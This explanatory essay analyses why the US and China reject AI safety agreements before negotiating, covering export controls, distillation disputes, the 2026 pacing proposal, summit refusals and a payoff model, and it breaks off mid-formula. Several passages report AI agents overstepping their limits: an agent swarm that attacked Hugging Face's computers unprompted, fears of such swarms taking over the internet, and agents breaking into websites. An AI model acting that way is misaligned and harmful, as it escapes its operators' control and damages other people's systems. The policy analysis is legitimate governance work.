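# Why rival states and developers reject AI safety agreements before negotiating, and how to design against it

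## What it means to reject an AI safety agreement before negotiation

An AI safety regime is a set of rules that several countries or companies share, with or without a treaty, to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Those dangers include terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, hackers using it to cripple power grids or hospitals, and AI systems escaping their operators' control. Most proposed regimes concern frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time.

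Early rejection is the refusal of a proposed regime before the parties have negotiated its terms. The proposer may be a state, a company or a private group. The refusal may be public, as when a president announces it in front of cameras, or private, as when an official lets an invitation lapse.

### Four kinds of refusal

News reports use the word "reject" for four different events:

1. A government refuses to talk. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal discussions with China on AI governance. They saw AI as a race with a single winner.
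2. A government will talk, but not on the proposed terms. When Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for a worldwide slowdown, a Chinese foreign-ministry spokesman answered with a warning against "fearmongering", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The same ministry was urging all parties to work together on AI.
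3. A government takes part and then does not sign. The United States and Britain attended the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and declined its closing declaration, which more than 60 governments signed, China's among them, as reported in Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025).
4. A government signs and does not ratify, so the treaty never binds it. The clearest example comes from arms control: China and the United States both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it.

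Early rejection covers both refusing to talk and refusing the terms. A government that rejects a finished text has read the terms, so the proposer can ask which part it objected to. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports a partial answer from British officials, who thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided hard questions about national security. A drafter can work on those objections. Failure to ratify usually stems from the legislature or a change of government at home, and offering the rival better terms will not fix it.

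Real cases are not always so clear-cut. Chinese officials have often asked the United States to relax its limits on chip sales as a condition for discussing AI, according to the Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Such a precondition is a refusal to talk, but it also shows what the refusing side wants in return, which may be the most useful thing about it. A delegation can also attend talks but refuse to discuss the subject, as Chinese officials did in Geneva in 2024 when they set aside American worries about runaway AI and turned to the chip limits.

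### Who can refuse

A veto holder is a party whose consent a regime needs to work. For most proposals on frontier AI, the veto holders include at least the governments of the United States and China, because companies in those two countries train the strongest models. Whether there are others depends on the proposal. A hotline between Washington and Beijing needs only those two governments, while a ceiling on the size of training runs also needs the consent of any other country with enough chips to exceed it.

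It is not always clear whose consent counts inside a government. The Hindustan Times reported that American officials find it hard to know whom to negotiate with because several Chinese agencies oversee AI, and that the Trump administration is also divided on regulation. Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier talks, complained that China's "scripted" diplomacy is poorly suited to a fast-moving subject. Negotiators who may only read out prepared positions cannot accept a proposal, even if their superiors might favor it.

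Developers, the companies and laboratories that train frontier or near-frontier models, can refuse to take part in an agreement or lobby their government to reject it. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, recall that companies denied the first AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, early access to their technology. Even a modest agreement between states depends on these firms, since they usually learn first when something has gone wrong. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that international governance could concentrate on the world's five to ten largest companies. Covering so few companies makes a regime easier to monitor, but it also makes the regime depend more on each one.

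### What proposals ask for

Proposals range from a paragraph of shared aims to an end to whole lines of research, and the objections change along the way.

Statements of principle are the least demanding agreements, because signatories endorse some aims and accept no inspection. The Paris declaration called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other things, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Some principles are never written down. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. States may reject even a statement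 of principle, as the United States and Britain did in Paris.

Parties to an incident channel agree to warn each other when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm. The channel is a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities. Trump and Xi agreed to set one up in September 2026. Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to cover events such as an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into websites in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. The channel also needs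 technical staff and some protection for sensitive information, because a rival could learn about an AI system from a warning about its accident.

Shared testing standards go further, since the parties have to agree on what counts as dangerous. In a light version, developers on both sides would publish safety evaluations of new models after release. Belfield describes a heavier version in which national safety institutes harmonise their tests and an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, checks that countries apply them. Bessent said in November 2026 that the US-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Chinese officials want an equal say in defining the threats and insist that Chinese models are as safe as American ones, so they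 would immediately object to a test that American institutes had written alone.

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Under pacing, the parties begin to give up capability itself, and a party that cheats gains ground on those that comply. The parties therefore need verification, a way to check that others are keeping the agreement, but no independent method of checking an AI agreement is in place yet.

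A halt to superintelligence research is the most demanding kind of agreement. It would forbid anyone to build AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field, which is what researchers mean by "superintelligence". In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, called for a ban of this kind in American law. An international ban would need the consent of every state able to do the research, for as long as the ban lasted. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Despite its name, then, the official US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue is about AI in general, and its announced topics are warnings, testing and human oversight.

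### Who leads, and the quarrels over chips and copying

American companies lead in both models and computing power at the end of 2026. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a combined index of many tests from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The gap varies by measure and month. In early October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the leading Chinese model only 3 per cent behind on a different benchmark, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

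Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, comes mainly from advanced chips in data centres. By one estimate, China has access to a seventh as much compute as America. Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, is short of the fast memory they need. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would still produce only about 11 per cent as much as Nvidia, the American market leader.

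Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad, and the ones at issue here are mainly American limits on selling chips and chipmaking tools to China. Exporters apply for licences, which officials normally refuse under a "presumption of denial". In January 2026 the US Commerce Department moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from that presumption to case-by-case review for buyers in China, which gives exporters a real chance of approval. One condition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps shipments of a chip to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

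In November the department closed a loophole in the controls that Chinese firms had been using to rent computing power from data centres in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. The threshold is equivalent to several hundred H200s. If the data centre will not give enough information about its customers, officials presume that the supplier knew. The department issued the rule just as Trump began a trip to China to meet Xi, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

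These controls affect how Chinese officials interpret any American safety proposal, because American officials state the purpose of the controls openly. The January rule cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said of an earlier round that "Tripping others won't make you run faster" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs*, 2025). Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally view any American initiative to restrict a capability as "a trap". When an American proposes limiting compute for safety, Chinese officials therefore hear a request to agree to restrictions that the United States already imposes on them by law.

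The American complaint is about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. This costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale and stripping out safety protocols, but did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this. By 8 September, three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms and added that the Chinese government was probably aware, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Chinese officials called the accusation groundless, and China's commerce ministry defended distillation as standard industry practice.

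Distillation matters to both sides' objections. American critics of an agreement can point to it as a reason to expect free-riding, since a firm can profit from copying a leader's work while the leader bears the burden of restraint. For Chinese developers, a crackdown on distillation is an obstacle to catching up, on top of the chip controls.

### Why early rejection matters, and when it is justified

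Rejecting an agreement before negotiation can lock the parties into positions before they have exchanged any facts. The parties themselves hold some of the facts that might settle an objection, such as which incidents a developer has had and how it tests its models, and these come out mainly through contact. Chinese officials are reluctant to commit to formal talks until the Americans clarify their goals, although talks are one way to clarify them. Public statements also make it harder to change position later, because an official who has denounced a plan as containment must explain why a revised version is not.

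The effect has limits. On 14 September 2026, Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy", and Chinese state media also dismissed Amodei's plan. Six days later, Bessent announced that a US-China dialogue on AI existed, and the leaders agreed on the incident channel by the end of the month. One episode proves little, but both governments were evidently still willing to discuss AI after rejecting a particular plan.

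Some early rejections are also justified, because some proposals are unequal and a party can see this from the text. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and building on existing American export controls. States without a certified system of AI regulation could not import advanced chips. He also explores a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs, and leaves agreements with adversaries to its final phase. States that complied with the chip agreement could buy the chips, but a Chinese official could still conclude before any meeting that the package would place the most important work in American hands.

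American officials have their own reasons for caution. According to the Los Angeles Times, officials in Washington believe that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and an Obama-era cybersecurity agreement disadvantaged American companies. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and was interviewed by the newspaper, wants any AI diplomacy with China to rest on realistic expectations. Talks can also do harm even if they produce nothing. American officials allege that China sends spies to the unofficial meetings where academics and retired officials prepare for formal talks.

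McBride and Thierer go further and advise the United States to refuse formally binding limits in general. They accept that dialogue is wise, but they argue that authoritarian states would cheat, so any limit would in practice bind only the Americans. A Chinese official might object to particular clauses in Belfield's package, and a proposer could check that complaint against the text and perhaps redraft. Redrafting can't answer the objection that states would cheat, because that is a prediction about their conduct. Answering it would take inspections good enough to catch cheating, and McBride and Thierer think it highly unlikely that anyone would give inspectors the necessary access to models, data and code.

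## How governments have rejected AI safety proposals since 2024

In one week of September 2026, Chinese officials and President Trump dismissed the same proposal for opposite reasons. This is the fullest public record of a proposal being rejected before negotiations began. Talks had looked fairly likely at the start of the month. Trump expected formal discussions on AI in September, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to work with Washington on what the two presidents had already agreed, according to an article on the website of CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai.

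### The pacing essay and its China clauses

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation. They accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the capabilities of American models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

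Four days later Anthropic's chief executive published a plan for slowing AI down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI systems had been helping to build their successors since about the summer, and capabilities were rising much faster as a result. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted companies to take long enough over each model to make it safe, without stopping training altogether, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had done so.

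The plan has three steps, which Amodei said need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees have. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines the training process as well as the finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once.
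2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, since competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

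*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of ambition for the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei's precedent for this was SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. The article objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei thought an agreement on a full pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

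Alongside the three steps, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted penalties for unauthorised distillation. He aimed to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible".

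Amodei wrote that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes. Shultz (2026) quotes and attacks this passage in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If the companies slowed by more than that, Amodei expected projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to overtake them, run the risks that American firms were avoiding and, even if nothing went wrong, put China in a position to "militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't stop alone but says Amodei asserts the military threat more than he demonstrates it, because he never specifies which capabilities the lead would consist of or how a better model turns into military control.

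The chip controls therefore can't simply be dropped from the plan, because in Amodei's reasoning they make the American slowdown feasible. A Chinese reader would notice that the controls were to start or continue immediately, while cooperation with China was the step he was least sure of.

### The replies of 13 and 14 September

The first replies to Amodei's essay came on Sunday 13 September. Editors at Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, called it "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI. They also accused Amodei of wanting to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of global AI governance, in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

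On the same day, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, published an essay on social media. He accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hold back other countries' innovation. He warned that the newest American models could find software weaknesses at scale and carry out complex hacking, putting China's critical infrastructure at risk. Chen's essay was probably not a reply to Amodei's, since it appeared within a day of it and dealt mostly with spies and hostile forces. But Chen also called for faster work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). Two of the most hostile Chinese texts of that weekend therefore differed on whether to discuss AI's dangers at all, since the newspaper treated the safety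 argument as a cover while Chen made one himself.

On Monday a reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about the essay. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together on AI. He did not discuss any of the three steps.

It is less clear what the commerce ministry was responding to. Stan reports that the ministry, in comments Global Times published on Monday, took the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". KPBS says the ministry was responding to the distillation advisory and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". If KPBS is right, the ministry was defending Chinese companies against three American security agencies and said little about pacing, so the remark would not count as a second official rejection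 of the plan.

Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers, whose objections were more specific than the officials'. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, said that Amodei admits pacing will need China's cooperation while asking for restrictions to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so it would gain commercially if they fell behind. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary firm. Liu's point helps explain why Chinese officials responded to a chief executive's personal essay as though it were American policy.

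Trump, by contrast, played down the calls for a slowdown on Sunday, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On Monday he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. By then the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay.

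Both governments refused the terms but remained open to talks, as they showed later that month by agreeing to a dialogue. Nobody had asked either of them to sign anything, because Amodei had no authority to make an offer on behalf of the United States.

Some American commentary made the Chinese reply sound more final than it was. Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but it came from a Global Times editorial. The paper's editorials are often harsher than foreign ministry statements, and they do not commit the government to anything. A drafter trying to learn what Beijing would accept should give more weight to Guo's sentence about working together.

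### How far the two objections hold up

The containment charge is mostly accurate as a description of the text. Amodei asked for restrictions aimed at China and said their purpose was to keep China behind. In an earlier paper on American leadership in 2028, his company, Anthropic, also urged policymakers to tighten controls on computing power for Chinese laboratories and to disrupt distillation. In June, the Western technology news site The Decoder said a previous essay by Amodei read like a Cold War playbook, three months before Global Times used the phrase.

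The charge that Amodei would exclude China from governance is weaker. His third step includes China, and he wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". In a later CBS News interview, which Shultz discusses, he said he thought the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. But he did not explain what China would receive for joining. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked from Beijing's side, if the United States wants China's help on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

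Two months later the terms had not changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the new incident channel with China but ruled out a pause, partly to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. The Chinese objection was therefore to a fixed part of the plan, and clarification would not have resolved it.

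Trump predicts that China will overtake American firms if they slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese firms are about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow. They gain from distillation, from reading American research, and from using training methods that others have already proved, so they would have less to copy if American firms slowed down. If copying gives Chinese firms six months of progress, and American firms hold each new model back for six extra months of testing, Chinese firms lose about six months of new models to learn from and the gap hardly changes. Cutting the computing power of American firms would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes several times more computing than the one before.

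These figures are rough and depend on how much Chinese progress comes from following American companies. If they are about right, Trump's prediction is too pessimistic about a modest slowdown. Chinese officials would also have some grounds for suspicion, since American companies could slow down, call it restraint, and stay ahead.

Taken literally, Trump's slogan "whoever wins AI, wins" means that second place is worth nothing, which is a stronger claim than that China would catch up. The New Indian Express article applies a model of a two-party race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. In the model, the outcome depends on the gap between the parties, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and how uncertain it is that there is a prize at all. Both parties pause if both fear losing control enough,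 but a pause by the leader fails if the laggard would use it to sprint ahead. A very large advantage of winning leaves fewer cases in which any agreement makes sense, and Trump's slogan puts that advantage at its maximum. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. On this account, Amodei's appeal to the danger of AI might do more to bring China into an agreement than his chip controls would. The model simplifies a great deal, though, and neither government acts as a single player.

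Trump was also less consistent about China than the slogan suggests. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he had been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips and that his administration had held back from sanctioning Chinese firms over distillation. A government that believed second place was worthless would be unlikely to sell chips to its closest competitor. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributed part of this restraint to China's power to cut off rare earths, the metals that American weapons makers need.

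### Geneva, May 2024

The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, ran into the same dispute over chips. The Biden administration had tightened its limits on chip exports seven months earlier.

Both governments published accounts of the meeting, which was about shared dangers, and each reported raising a complaint about the other. The White House called the exchange candid and constructive, and said the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions and pressure on China's AI sector, and that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

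Seth Center's complaint about scripted diplomacy and Jake Sullivan's remark about a trap explain the poor result differently and suggest different remedies. If the problem was scripted diplomacy, technical experts free to improvise might have done better than the foreign ministry's department for North America, which led the Chinese side. If the problem was fear of a trap, better-qualified delegates would have raised the chip limits too. The Chinese account fits Sullivan's explanation more closely because it focused on those limits.

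Geneva therefore counts as a refusal to talk, but a temporary one, since the two sides reached an agreement on nuclear command and control six months later. That agreement did not cover chips or require either side to give up computing power. One success on so narrow a point doesn't prove that dropping chips from the agenda is enough to secure an agreement.

### Paris, February 2025

Dozens of governments at the Paris summit called for firmer rules to keep AI open and ethical, according to Kauno diena's *Kinija atmeta technologijų „politizavimą“*. China signed, but the United States refused.

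Britain partly explained its refusal, but America's reasons have to be inferred mostly from Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. According to Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu*, he also told other governments that working with "authoritarian regimes" on AI would chain them to a master who wanted to seize their information infrastructure. Lighter wording in the declaration might have met his objection to regulation, but no change to the text could have met his objection to working with such regimes while China was a signatory.

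A day later Guo Jiakun, the spokesman who would answer Amodei in 2026, said that China attached great importance to AI safety and opposed drawing lines based on ideology, stretching the idea of national security, and politicising trade and technology. He used nearly the same words nineteen months later, although Vance had warned countries against working with China and Amodei was proposing, with reservations, to work with it. This suggests that part of the Chinese response is a standing formula. Even so, the formula expresses a consistent objection to rules that sort countries by political system, as Amodei's second step does.

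### The United Nations, 2025 and 2026

American officials have been most blunt about the United Nations. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He appealed instead to national independence and sovereignty.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel assesses evidence and can't regulate anyone, but the American representative called it a significant overreach of the UN's mandate.

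With its vote, the United States rejected the result of a process it had taken part in. Kratsios's speech went further and amounted to a refusal to talk at all in that forum. His government was still prepared to discuss AI with China directly. The day before the speech, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN would help. The administration evidently objected less to international checks than to bodies in which it could be outvoted. Proposers who want American consent would do better to start with an agreement between governments than with a new UN agency. China prefers the reverse, as its Geneva account shows, so the choice of forum can itself provoke a rejection.

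### A Coruña and Pax Silica

In February 2026, 85 states attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, and 35 of them signed its declaration. The United States and China declined. The declaration set out 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. Both countries had endorsed a vaguer statement at the first of these summits, in The Hague in 2023. The United States also endorsed a second statement in Seoul in 2024, but China did not.

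Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the participants' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while adversaries go ahead. That would explain why support fell as the principles grew more concrete, although strained relations between the United States and its European allies may have contributed. As in Paris, some governments took part in A Coruña without signing. Later the same month, the United States joined China and some 80 other governments in endorsing the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi, a voluntary text that called for secure and trustworthy AI in language close to the Paris declaration's. The Trump administration does sign some statements of principle, and a government that rejects a declaration one year may endorse a similar one the next.

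China's objection to Pax Silica is different because nobody had asked China to accept anything. Pax Silica is an American-led group, launched in December 2025, that aims to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to chips, among trusted partners. When the group issued a declaration in November 2026, its members wanted to loosen China's hold on those supply chains. An outsider's objection to an economic bloc fits none of the four kinds of refusal, and a forecaster shouldn't count it as evidence that China would reject a safety regime. But if Pax Silica's members later propose shared safety rules, Chinese officials may well treat the rules as an extension of the bloc.

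### What the recurring words may mean

Most of these rejections use the same few phrases. A government may use one to express an interest that different terms might satisfy, or only as a stock phrase. For each phrase, the table lists a possible concession and conduct that would be a reason not to take the phrase at face value.

| Wording | Who used it | Interest it may point to | Change in terms that would answer it | Sign that it is only rhetoric |
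|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment, "Cold War playbook" | Global Times editors, on the pacing essay | Access to chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing power | Negotiate safety rules apart from export controls, or ease named controls as China complies | They reject a version with no chip clauses just as quickly |
| Hegemony, monopoly | China's commerce ministry | A market for Chinese models and a say in technical standards | Write the tests jointly and apply the same distillation rules to every developer | Officials decline an offer of joint drafting |
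| Fearmongering | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | Not having China cast as the danger | Describe risks by type of system and share the incident data behind them | Officials still refuse to discuss dangers that their own government warns about |
| Exclusive bloc | Global Times editors; Guo in 2025, on ideological lines | A seat where the rules are written | Bring China in at the drafting stage, with membership open to any state that complies | China stays out after an invitation on equal terms |
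| Loss of sovereignty | Michael Kratsios at the UN; The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty* | Control over domestic law and companies | National agencies enforce the rules, and any party may withdraw after notice | The speaker demands stronger international powers over a rival |
| Conspiracy, hoax | President Trump | Growth, and suspicion that companies want rules that suit them | Have people with no stake in the leading companies draft and audit the rules | The speaker adopts similar measures under another name |
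| Helping the rival win | President Trump; Vance made a related point about partners | Keeping a lead | Start both sides' duties on the same day and suspend them if either cheats | The speaker rejects a version that preserves the lead, or helps the rival in other ways |

American critics often object both that an agreement would weaken US sovereignty and that it would help the rival. The Dossier, a commentary site, raised both objections to a letter in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. Its writer feared that the signatories would staff an unaccountable committee, and compared the idea with the Paris climate agreement, under which America promised early cuts while China could let its emissions rise until about 2030. The comparison is unfair to China's later record, since China has built more wind and solar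 power than any other country, but drafters can address the concern by changing obligations that bind one side first. They can do less about the writer's other complaint, that nobody could check what Chinese companies were doing.

Guo's charge of "fearmongering" was more likely an objection to being told that China was the danger than a denial that AI is dangerous, since Chen Yixin has warned about AI-enabled hacking. A proposal that describes the same hazards without ranking countries would be an easy way to test this reading.

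The evidence for China's complaint about containment is mixed. American rules now let Chinese buyers apply for the H200 chip, but they have avoided it because Beijing wants to develop its own chip industry. An offer of more such chips would therefore be worth less to China than its complaints imply, though chipmaking tools might be worth much more. Yet the complaint also reflects a real loss of access. In June 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both models offline worldwide because it could not check who its users were. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, called the demand an echo of Cold War tactics.

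"Hegemony" is a broader charge and less useful to a drafter. A Chinese commentary, translated by the China newsletter Sinocism, applied the word to Anthropic because of an alleged security flaw in its coding tool, which had no connection to any safety agreement. A proposer who hears it should ask which standard or market the speaker has in mind before offering a concession.

Chinese officials object that an American-led coalition would be an exclusive bloc, but American officials could say the same of some of China's own plans. Xi, for example, has called for a framework for AI governance among the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Toda Peace Institute, which studies conflict, proposes giving the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body broader than any one coalition, with the UN involved. This would answer the Chinese objection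 but raise the American one about sovereignty.

By November, weeks after the "conspiracy" accusation, the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that encouraged steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Amodei noted this with approval. Either Trump had never been angry about that part of the plan, or a White House label made it acceptable. In both cases, a drafter who had read "conspiracy" as a rejection of the whole essay would have dropped the one step the administration went on to support.

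## Working out whether a proposal is one-sided

Chinese state media said that Amodei's plan would hold China back, and Trump said that slowing down would let China win. A drafter can check complaints like these by comparing what each party could expect with the agreement and without it:

1. Write down what a party expects if there is no agreement: its chance of winning the race, the risk of a catastrophe, and any restrictions it already lives under.
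2. Work out what the same party expects if everyone keeps the agreement.
3. Repeat both estimates using that party's own beliefs. The proposer's beliefs only show whether the proposer should sign.
4. Suppose that the agreement collapses halfway, or that the other side secretly breaks it, and work out who is ahead at that point.
5. Compare the parties' gains, in case one of them cares about its rival's gain as well as its own.

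If a party expects to do worse with the agreement than without it, the proposal is one-sided against that party, and presenting it better won't help. A party that gains, but less than its rival, has a weaker complaint, though it may still refuse.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Two countries are racing to build a powerful AI system. Winning is worth 100, and a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 for each country. In a race the leader wins with probability 0.7 and the rival with probability 0.3, and there is a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. A proposed freeze would cut that risk to 5 per cent and split the prize 80 to 20. Each country's expected payoff is its share of the prize times the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, minus 100 times the risk of one.

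| | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Race, 20% risk | 0.80 × 70 − 0.20 × 100 = 36 | 0.80 × 30 − 0.20 × 100 = 4 |
| Freeze, 5% risk | 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 100 = 71 | 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14 |
| Gain from the freeze | 35 | 10 |

Both countries gain. The lower risk of catastrophe is worth 15 to each. Allowing for that risk, the leader's expected winnings from the prize rise from 56 to 76, while the rival's fall from 24 to 19. The rival in effect gives up 5 in expected winnings to get 15 in safety.

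That is only a good deal if the rival believes in the danger. Call its own estimate of the race risk *r*. It is indifferent between racing and freezing when

30 × (1 − *r*) − 100 × *r* = 14,

which gives *r* = 16/130, or about 12.3 per cent. A rival that puts the risk at 10 per cent expects 17 from the race and 14 from the freeze, so it should refuse. The leader, by contrast, would sign even if it thought racing was perfectly safe, since it would then expect 70 from the race and 71 from the freeze. A proposer in the leader's position could easily miss the problem, because no estimate of the risk would make the freeze look bad from its side.

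The 12.3 per cent figure assumes that the rival accepts the 5 per cent estimate for the freeze. A rival that thinks racing is fairly safe probably thinks freezing is safer. If it believes that a freeze removes three quarters of the risk from racing, it refuses when it puts that risk below 10 per cent, rather than below 12.3 per cent.

The rival's choice also depends on how likely it thinks it is to win. At the original 20 per cent risk, it does better by racing if it puts that chance above 42.5 per cent. Some Chinese developers are confident. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, and Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long".

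Beliefs about the danger do seem to differ between the two countries. Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese companies are also working on AI that improves itself, but think the point of no return is a long way off because they are short of computing power. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and worry more about deepfakes of political leaders and chatbots that unsettle society. Chan asks why they would accept a slowdown if they don't expect a crisis soon, and on the numbers above they would not.

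### Freezing a lead in place

A freeze applies the same rule to everyone, but the parties stop in different places. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the source of the KU Leuven race model, give a formula for when a party would keep a pause that the other side is also keeping:

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)) × *q* − 1

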